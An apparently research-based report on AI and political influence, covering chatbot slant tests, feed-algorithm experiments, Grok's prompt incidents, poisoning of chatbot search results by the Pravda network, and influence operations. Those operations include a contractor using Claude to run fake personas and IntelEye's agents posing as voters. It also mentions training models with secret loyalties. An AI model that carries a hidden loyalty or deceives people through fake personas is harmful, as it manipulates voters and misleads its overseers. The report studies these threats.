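In most of these experiments, the researchers created the slant themselves. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, has tried to measure the slant that models already have. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan, and gave each model the same requests about both topics in a pair. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and suggested criticising particular practices instead. A user who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

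GPT-5.5 then graded every model's answers, including its own, on two measures. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether a model treats both topics in a pair with similar language, caveats and scrutiny. "Helpfulness consistency" measures how directly it does what the user asked. Phan and colleagues use both because a model could look balanced by hedging about everything, or look helpful by adopting whatever slant the question invites.

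GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for sentiment and 76.3% for helpfulness. The best of the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The ranking was the same when other AI models did the grading. CAIS (2026) then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for helpful answers and for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Its sentiment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. CAIS presents this training as an effective way to make chatbots inform people without manipulating them.

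The improvement is large, but the scores do not show which side a model favours. The helpfulness score is an average over all answers, so it also falls when a model is equally unhelpful to both sides. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on a different test of even-handedness, so how slanted a model looks depends heavily on the test. The trained model learned balance from examples that Google's Gemini wrote, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any slant in those examples would carry over. They did not test whether the slanted answers changed readers' minds.

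If 1,000 prompts can move a small model towards the political middle, a similar effort could probably move it away from the middle. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work by David Rozado, who found that a small amount of training could shift models to any point on the political spectrum. Someone could use such training to give a model a secret loyalty.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

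In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them afterwards.

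Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. People given the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

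Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of these effects. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right, while switching it off barely changed scores.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Someone might see a conservative activist's post in the algorithmic feed, follow the activist, and go on seeing those posts after switching to the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on did start following more conservative activists. The researchers also found that, by the end of the experiment, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

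Another possible explanation is that the 24% of users who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment respond differently from people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish to be in control.

Participants knew which feed they were on, so this experiment cannot show how many people would notice a change in ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a less visible method, a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 consenting Americans in real time during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic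 practices, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American attitudes, but they did not test whether the shifts lasted. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that had not happened.

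### Why the Facebook and Instagram studies found nothing

Earlier research by academics working with Meta, published in 2023, reached a different result. During the 2020 US election, they moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that changed how much people saw from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

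The results conflict less than they seem to. The Meta researchers found no political effect when they switched an algorithm off, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues. If years of algorithmic recommendations had already shaped which accounts people followed, a few months without the algorithm might not undo that. Nobody in the Meta study switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, so the study could not measure the effect of first exposure.

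Results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Even when the algorithm was switched on, Gauthier and colleagues found no change in which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. They did find changes in people's priorities and opinions about current events, which are probably easier to move. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but they targeted the most hostile posts directly, while switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. People also come to X more for politics than they do to Meta's platforms. The Meta results are still good evidence against the idea that any change to a feed will sway its users.

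### Slant without intent

None of this shows that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted the algorithm to favour conservatives. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets a reaction could favour one side by accident if that side's activists are better at provoking people. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a study that found that Twitter's algorithm prioritised right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

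This does not prove the slant was innocent either, because an owner could notice that an accidental slant suits them and decide to leave it alone. This would fall between covert control and a general bias, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to prove because the owner would not have to give any instructions. Experiments on feeds can show how an algorithm affects people, but evidence of intent has to come from sources such as internal messages or former employees.

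### What a small slant is worth to a channel's owner

If a platform or assistant has 100 million users and a slant changes the views of 0.1% of them, that is 100,000 people. The 0.1% is an assumption. It is far smaller than the effects in the experiments, but most of those experiments used strong slants or measured opinions straight away, and a mild slant could have no effect.

The table compares this owner with the outside campaign that contacted a million strangers and persuaded 300 of them.

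| Actor | People reached | Share whose view changes | People whose view changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside campaign | 1 million | 0.03% | 300 |
| Outside campaign, twice as persuasive | 1 million | 0.06% | 600 |
| Channel owner | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Channel owner, a tenth as effective | 100 million | 0.01% | 10,000 |

To match the 100,000 minds the owner changes, the campaign would have to contact about 333 million people, at a cost of nearly $17 million if $50 still bought a thousand views. The owner already has its audience, so it pays almost nothing extra. Doubling the campaign's persuasive skill would change 300 more minds, while an owner with a third of the campaign's success rate would still change 10,000. Skill is also easier to acquire than an audience of 100 million regular users, because anyone can download a persuasive model.

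Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Science News that flipping an election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Our imaginary owner would fall short, because Pennsylvania has about 4% of the US population, and only about 4,000 of the 100,000 would live there if users were spread evenly across the country. The owner would need to strengthen the slant or aim it at that state. Rival channels might also lean the other way, and some of the changes would fade unless the slant continued.

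Outsiders would find it very hard to detect an effect as small as 0.1 percentage points. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the margins of error on political opinions were roughly 4 to 6 points, at least 40 times as large. By the standard sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 3.9 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point change in a view that half of people hold. The two groups together would be roughly 100 times the size of the largest chatbot experiment. Asking people's views beforehand would reduce the number needed, but probably only to the hundreds of thousands.

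A platform's owner could run a test that large on its own users, though it would have to survey them or infer their views from what they click. Outsiders often do not know what to test. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the main AI companies know little about how those companies configure their assistants or how often they change the settings. If a company changes an assistant for everyone at once, there is no unaffected group to compare users with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the recommended products often changed when the same question was repeated, so an auditor would have to ask many times to tell a slight preference for one company's products from ordinary variation.

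## Measurements of chatbots and accounts in public use

In 2025, a series of mishaps with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, gave outsiders an unusually clear view of how a company sets up its assistant.

### Grok's instructions in May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok's replies to X users repeatedly brought up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in response to unrelated questions. One such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

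xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt, a set of instructions that a company's software adds to every conversation and that users normally don't see. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. Someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, without authorisation, so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on. It admitted that the change had got around its usual code review but did not say who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

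Anyone could see the answers, and xAI's own account establishes that somebody intended them. It doesn't establish whether that person acted alone, because an employee with a grievance would have left the same words in the prompt as one following a superior's quiet request.

Users noticed within hours because the instruction also affected answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have taken them for Grok's ordinary output.

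### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025), and xAI removed one of Grok's instructions. According to Willison's *Grok* (2025), the instruction was apparently a line encouraging politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI had chosen the instruction, but it is hard to believe that it wanted the result. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts.

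When people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes looked up Musk's first. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported. Its visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and it answered "Israel".

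The model did not always behave this way. For another user, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, it searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for each side.

Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt, which instructed the model to look for sources representing all parties. His best guess was that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had inferred that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction to answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

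Grok 4 is probably the deployed model that Kwon and colleagues mention in their paper on secret loyalties, but the evidence here suggests an accident rather than a deliberate loyalty. Outsiders could investigate the behavior because Grok 4 displayed its searches. If xAI had instead trained Grok 4 to express Musk's opinions, the model could have given the same answers without searching, and the published prompts would have looked just as harmless.

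A later audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), had the same difficulty. It compared conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 with the same conversations with Grok 4.3 from July. The two versions took different positions on abortion and differed in which users they gave an opinion to, with the newer one more willing to answer conservatives. The change is consistent with Musk's public statements, but the audit could not determine whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available. The audit also found that Grok, unlike the other assistants, matched its answers on gun control to the identity a user had revealed when discussing abortion, which would make it less effective at spreading its owner's views.

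*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Musk publicly invited users to submit "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. He also said that a lightweight version of Grok would replace X's recommendation algorithm. A change to the Grok models could then affect both the chatbot's answers and the posts people see on X. Musk's statements are evidence of what he wants, but they do not show why Grok gave any particular answer.

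### How mass-published pages reach a chatbot's answers

Someone who does not own a chatbot can still try to influence it by publishing web pages. Developers train their models on text from the web, and a model trained on thousands of pages containing a claim is more likely to repeat it. Influencing a model this way takes months, and users do not see where the claim came from.

Live search is much faster. Many chatbots run a search while answering. Their software copies passages from the results into the text that the model reads, and the model bases its answer on them. A page published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon, and the answer often includes a link that researchers can trace.

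The best-known attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it had about 150 websites that copied material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published about 3.6 million articles in dozens of languages in 2024. The French agency Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites. By 2026, the network had nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39 (2026).

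One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X averaged 23 followers. This low readership is the main reason to think that the network's operators are writing for machines, a tactic that the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, calls "LLM grooming". But it could also mean that the network is bad at attracting readers.

The Pravda network's pages can reach training data through Wikipedia, which AI developers use heavily. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network. Some developers now remove the network's pages before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes. NewsGuard doubts that such filtering can fully work, because the network keeps adding domains and its claims also appear in the sources it copies.

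### Why one test found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of their 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues at the universities of Manchester and Bern then put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They repeated each question from two countries and got 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and two-thirds of those came from Gemini. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes another test from the same year, which used newer false claims from Russia, China and Iran.

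| Test | How researchers asked | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 claims, each asked neutrally, as if true, and by someone trying to produce misinformation | 10 | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions | 4 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims, each asked neutrally and as if true | 6 | About three-quarters debunked the claim |

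The first two tests differ mainly in how the researchers worded their questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone who wanted to generate misinformation, and some of these included tricks for getting around the model's safeguards. Another third assumed the false claim was true. For example, NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" about a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it.

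The mix of questions in a test can greatly change the overall rate at which a chatbot repeats false claims. Suppose that a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to questions that assume the claim, and 70% of answers to people trying to produce misinformation. With equal numbers of each type of question, the overall rate is 33.3%. If 95% of the questions are neutral, 4% assume the claim and 1% are malicious, the overall rate is 6.5%. The rates for each type of question are invented, because NewsGuard's report does not give results by type.

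Scoring probably widened the gap, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Timing may also have helped the chatbots in the test by Alyukov and colleagues. They ran it in late April, when NewsGuard had been publicly debunking several of the same claims for over a month, so chatbots with live search had better pages to find.

Chatbots sometimes repeat false claims even when the question is worded neutrally. When asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested stated it as fact.

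Alyukov and colleagues attribute the failures they found to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The chatbots they tested cited the Pravda network in 34 answers, nearly all from Copilot and all in response to questions about obscure claims. Three questions about widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no citations of the network. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would have cited Pravda across all kinds of questions.

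These 416 answers are a small sample, but they are good evidence against the idea that the network has infected chatbots generally. Obscurity does not explain the gap between the two tests, since ten of the academics' 13 questions were about obscure claims. The test provides little evidence about training data, because a citation shows that a chatbot found a page through live search. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to switch search off and compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

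Data voids are also a concern because someone could create or target one deliberately, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge. They doubt that Pravda does so, because it copies material indiscriminately, but a company that cares about a single technical standard could be more selective. It would need a few dozen plausible pages on a subject that nobody else writes about, rather than Pravda's 3.6 million on the news.

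The July 2026 test also compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by that standard. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That objection is fair if these rates are used to estimate how many people are misled, but it does not affect the comparison between tools.

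Later writing has relied more on the higher figure from 2025 than on the lower one. *TildeOpen LLM* cites it as a reason for filtering. *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, an October 2026 opinion piece by Vinci, a former CIA officer, relies on NewsGuard's tests to argue that chatbots regularly pass on the network's propaganda. It does not mention the academic result.

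### The false Talarico video

Live search is most vulnerable when a story is new. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X, in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual assault. The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms*.

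Researchers at Clemson University and the analysis firms Graphika and Alethea linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that three large accounts previously used by Storm-1516 reposted the video about 12 hours after it appeared. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), dated 21 October, reports that the real man whose name the video used said he was not the person in it.

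That same morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether Talarico had faced an accusation of sexual abuse. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the subject. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, since the video contained an accusation, but would have left out that the accuser was fake.

The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and carried it to a much broader audience than any social media meme could. The point about authority is plausible, but the article gives no figures for the audience. Hundreds of thousands of people saw the video on X, but nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many people asked the chatbots about it during the hours when the answers were wrong.

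Few people may have asked a chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. AI search summaries reach more people. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, about two in five voters had received election details from one (The Standard, 2026). Talarico won his race, and it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots.

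American campaigns are trying to influence what language models say. The Standard describes CampSight, a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks what the models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite most. Its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now".

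These groups work under their own names, unlike the Hanover Institute, the Israeli-funded think tank that apparently had the same aim. But a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate cannot tell that a campaign has tried to influence the answer. There is little public evidence on how well such services work. The research on data voids suggests that they would help an unknown council candidate more than a famous senator, about whom chatbots can find thousands of independent pages.

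### Counting fake accounts in the 2026 midterms

Cyabra, a social media monitoring company, looked for fake accounts in online discussion of six races in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio. It examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts, and its findings cover Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X between 31 August and 19 October. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) summarises the findings from a New York Times report.

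Cyabra judged about one in nine posts inauthentic and classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated. These accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by Georgia's candidates for governor. One account, which did not exist before April, posted nearly 11,000 times about the Senate race in Kansas. The accounts attacked candidates from both parties, and Cyabra could not establish who ran them.

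Cyabra uses AI tools and hundreds of signals to find such accounts, including when an account was created, whether it posts at the same moment as others, and whether it repeats their talking points. Its vice president, Keith Noble, says that some of the accounts belong to real people posing as someone else. The one-in-nine figure therefore doesn't measure how many accounts are bots or AI agents.

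Cyabra sells fake-account detection, so it benefits when people believe that fake accounts are common. The count may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to want an independent check. UA.News gives no error rates, and detection errors could completely change the result.

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag a real person, such as a retired activist who posts the party's slogans all day, or it can miss a fake account. Suppose that Cyabra's software catches 80% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If F of the 168,000 accounts are fake, it flags

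0.8F + 0.05(168,000 − F)

accounts. For this to equal 19,300, F must be about 14,500. The software would have correctly flagged about 11,600 of them, and the other 7,700 flagged accounts would belong to real people. The table gives the results for other assumed error rates.

| Real accounts wrongly flagged | Fake accounts caught | Fake accounts in the sample | Flagged accounts that are real people |
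|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 22,300 | 8% |
| 5% | 80% | 14,500 | 40% |
| 10% | 80% | 3,600 | 85% |
| 1% | 40% | 45,200 | 6% |

At a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, the software would flag 19,300 accounts even if every account were real. Because most accounts are real, a small change in this rate has a large effect on the number of accounts wrongly flagged.

Measuring the error rates is difficult because it requires accounts already known to be real or fake, and the known fakes are mostly ones that someone has caught. A detector may do well on those but badly on the uncaught ones, which matter most. Several of Cyabra's signals, such as simultaneous posting and repeated talking points, would also be poor at finding the varied, adaptive swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

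### Few people saw the accounts that researchers found

In Cyabra's study, real users received 99.8% of all views on X. Fake accounts wrote one in nine of the posts across four platforms. If the share was the same on X, an average fake post there got roughly a sixtieth of the views of a real one.

Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they attracted came from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Alethea reported that Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, targeted American, Israeli and French elections at the same time in early October, using more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to push more than 150,000 posts on X. US intelligence agencies concluded that foreign efforts to sway voters appeared minimal overall.

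Averages can hide rare successes, though. In January 2026, President Trump shared two clips that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of shops in California. They came from a YouTube channel of mostly AI-generated videos. One share by a president can bring a video more attention than thousands of fake accounts can. Semafor's *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* reports that YouTube has since worked with the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and removed more than 700 accounts, many of which had posted false or misleading videos about him or his state. Many such channels get little traction, and most AI spam on YouTube seems to be made to earn advertising money rather than to influence votes.

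The 99.8% figure also depends on how well Cyabra detected fake accounts. Any fake account that Cyabra missed counts as a real user, and views of its posts count as views of a real user's posts. If the most convincing fakes are the hardest to detect and the best at attracting readers, the figure would understate the reach of fake accounts by an unknown amount.

### AI-made advertisements and the election result

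Far more money went into AI content that campaigns published openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated adverts in the midterms. Their sponsors spent at least $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, and over 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* and CNA. The true total may be higher, because the project counts only adverts in which it can detect AI.

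These adverts usually concealed less than a front organisation does, because viewers could find out who had paid for them. But some viewers may have missed that the footage was fake. In an 85-second advert from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, an AI-generated James Talarico read out the real Talarico's old posts and added admiring remarks that he apparently never made. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* (Dale, 2026) describes the advert's "AI GENERATED" label as small, mostly faint and in a corner of the screen. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, thought most people would not immediately know the footage was fake.

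Democrats won a landslide, and Talarico was one of several candidates who won despite AI-made attacks. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the adverts' frequent absurdity could be one reason they failed to sway voters. The results are weak evidence of whether the adverts worked, because polls had predicted a Democratic victory and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the adverts. An advert could have gained a point for the side that ran it, even if that side lost the race by five.

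The judgement that foreign operations achieved little has the same problem, because it rests on discovered operations, and clumsy operations are probably more likely to be discovered. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may be discovered only much later, and that people who have been targeted have an incentive to keep quiet. Private messaging apps are also much harder to monitor than X. The Zurich team's accounts on Reddit became known only because the researchers told the moderators.

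The findings make a large, conspicuous and successful campaign unlikely, because it would have needed many readers and someone would probably have noticed. They are much less informative about small campaigns. Cyabra watched six prominent races, so an operation that changed 300 votes in a council election would not have appeared in its data.

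## Case reports on influence firms and front organisations

Cyabra could count suspicious accounts but not establish who ran them. Most public knowledge about the people behind such accounts comes from case reports, in which an AI developer or a platform describes an operation it has shut down. These reports cover contractors with several clients, a company whose AI agents joined an election debate, and a research centre whose staff did not know who employed them.

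### How a case becomes public

An AI developer can see what its users type. When an account looks suspicious, investigators can read its requests, look for other accounts that seem to belong to the same people, and search the web for posts that match the model's answers. They then ban the accounts and publish part of what they found. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the company finds cases using classifiers (programs that flag potentially harmful requests) and software that summarises large numbers of conversations.

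A platform can see which accounts post together and how many people view their posts, but not the instructions behind them. Neither platforms nor AI companies can normally see a contract between an operator and a client.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing leads. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute's website. The website's articles had not come from OpenAI's models. Brandt reports that Meta reviewed OpenAI's information and then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram.

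A ban does not necessarily end an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that had returned after the company reported on it a year earlier. The group was also making videos with other companies' AI tools, so no single developer could see all of its work.

Most news stories about a case rely on the same company report. Articles in English, Bulgarian and Ukrainian about OpenAI's October 2026 findings, for example, are not independent evidence.

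### A contractor with several clients

In April 2025, Anthropic reported banning a commercial operator that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. The operator sold "influence as a service" to clients in several countries.

The operator's software kept a structured file on each invented persona, including its characteristics, past activity and political themes, according to The Hacker News. Claude assessed posts by real users against a persona's politics and the client's aims. It then decided whether the persona should like the post, share it, comment on it or ignore it, and wrote any comment in the persona's voice and language. The operator also told the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm if someone accused them of being bots.

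This system resembles the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, although Anthropic calls this kind of automation only semi-autonomous.

The Hacker News reports at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a better place to do business than Europe because of Europe's regulations. Others supported political figures in Kenya and Albania, focused on energy security for European audiences, or focused on cultural identity for Iranian audiences.

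The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, an average of at least 200 each, but a person may barely notice a stranger's like. None of the content went viral. Anthropic thinks the operator cared more about building lasting relationships than about going viral, and mostly promoted moderate political views, which are less likely to make people suspicious. Anthropic's report doesn't track the opinions of the people the personas befriended, which researchers would need to do to find out whether this worked.

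A contractor can build one AI system and use it for many clients, including some who could never have built it themselves. Cheap AI might therefore spread influence to more actors while concentrating the ability to run influence campaigns in a few firms.

### IntelEye's AI agents

In 2026, a Tel Aviv company called IntelEye let AI agents run social media accounts with little or no human involvement. Former employees of NSO, an Israeli maker of hacking tools, founded the company in 2023. According to Ynet's report on a New York Times investigation, IntelEye bought about 10,000 accounts, and agents built on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran about 1,000 of them.

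The agents joined discussions about Israel's election by commenting on posts and videos and trying to start conversations. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, confirmed the numbers but denied that the company runs influence campaigns. He said the work was a defensive research experiment to learn how people might misuse models with weak safeguards. According to Sellek, the model chose the topics and wrote the text itself. He said that, in hindsight, the company should have told the platforms.

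Meta described an apparently coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and said its automated systems had removed most of them. In a recent report, Meta also mentioned AI-supported commercial activity based in Israel, but did not name IntelEye.

Meta's and Sellek's statements conflict less than they appear to, because Meta described what the fake accounts did and Sellek gave a reason for it. The accounts' mixed political views give his explanation some support, since a client who favoured one candidate would normally want all the accounts on one side. But a company could also use mixed accounts to inflame an argument or to show future clients that its system works. Testing a model's safeguards also does not obviously require 1,000 fake people in a real election debate. Whatever the motive, the people who talked to the agents were deceived, as were the Reddit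 users in the Zurich experiment.

The timing of the campaign is unclear. Ynet says that US intelligence and social media companies noticed it early in the year, while The Indian Express dates it to the summer. Neither outlet reports how many people saw the posts.

The Indian Express reports that nearly 80,000 accounts followed the invented Americans in a state-run Iranian campaign that used similar methods. So agent-run accounts can at least attract followers, though some of those followers may also have been fake.

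Outsiders know about the accounts, but because IntelEye used a downloadable model, they have to rely on the company's description of what it told the agents to do.

### Influence services for sale

Rybar is a pro-Kremlin media brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. According to Dagens, one of its apparent operators asked ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services offered to unnamed clients. The list included running accounts on X and Telegram, operating an investigative news website about Africa, and paying for placements in French-language media.

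The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other requests concerned elections in Burundi and Cameroon and ways to inflame protests in Madagascar. One project had a proposed budget of up to $600,000 a year. A mining company or a rich candidate could afford that, but few campaign groups could.

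OpenAI did not verify any activity on the ground that matched these plans. The plans are good evidence of what Rybar wanted clients to believe it could do, but clients may have turned them down, or Rybar may have lacked the people to carry them out.

The evidence about Rybar's online posts is better. In one case, an operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted them. The tweets got between 57 and more than 150,000 views, and the accounts had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers. Because the same model and prompt produced all seven tweets, the accounts' existing audiences probably explain much of the difference in views, although six accounts are too few to separate the effect of audience size from that of the wording.

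Leaked documents have drawn attention to another company, GoLaxy in China. A company may write more candidly in internal documents than in a sales proposal because it doesn't expect outsiders to read them. But leaked documents may still describe plans as finished products, and they do not show how many people a campaign reached. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* places GoLaxy within a large Chinese industry that monitors and manages public opinion for profit, partly through fake social media engagement. These firms mainly work on opinion inside China, where they serve the Communist Party's security priorities, though some are expanding to Western platforms.

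If GoLaxy is typical of this industry, exposing it would remove one of many suppliers, and its customers could switch to another.

### Copied research, real researchers and invented journalists

The International Burke Institute (IBI), a front organisation, copied other people's work to make itself look credible. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, but the website credited it to an Australian professor of food science.

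IBI claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the list also included at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of IBI. According to Meta, the operators also tried to put fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic websites.

The borrowed research surrounded a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and criticised Western countries. The operation mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the website. Most of these posts had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

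IBI disputed Le Monde's coverage of the case but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was the institute's partner. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences. OpenAI could not determine what connected them to the operators in Russia, so it remains unclear who knew what, even in this well-documented case.

The Social Research Center in Latin America used real researchers instead of copied articles. According to Antoniuk, the centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The Russian operators hired and directed its staff through an invented manager, Mia Clark, and paid their salaries. Lautman reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research.

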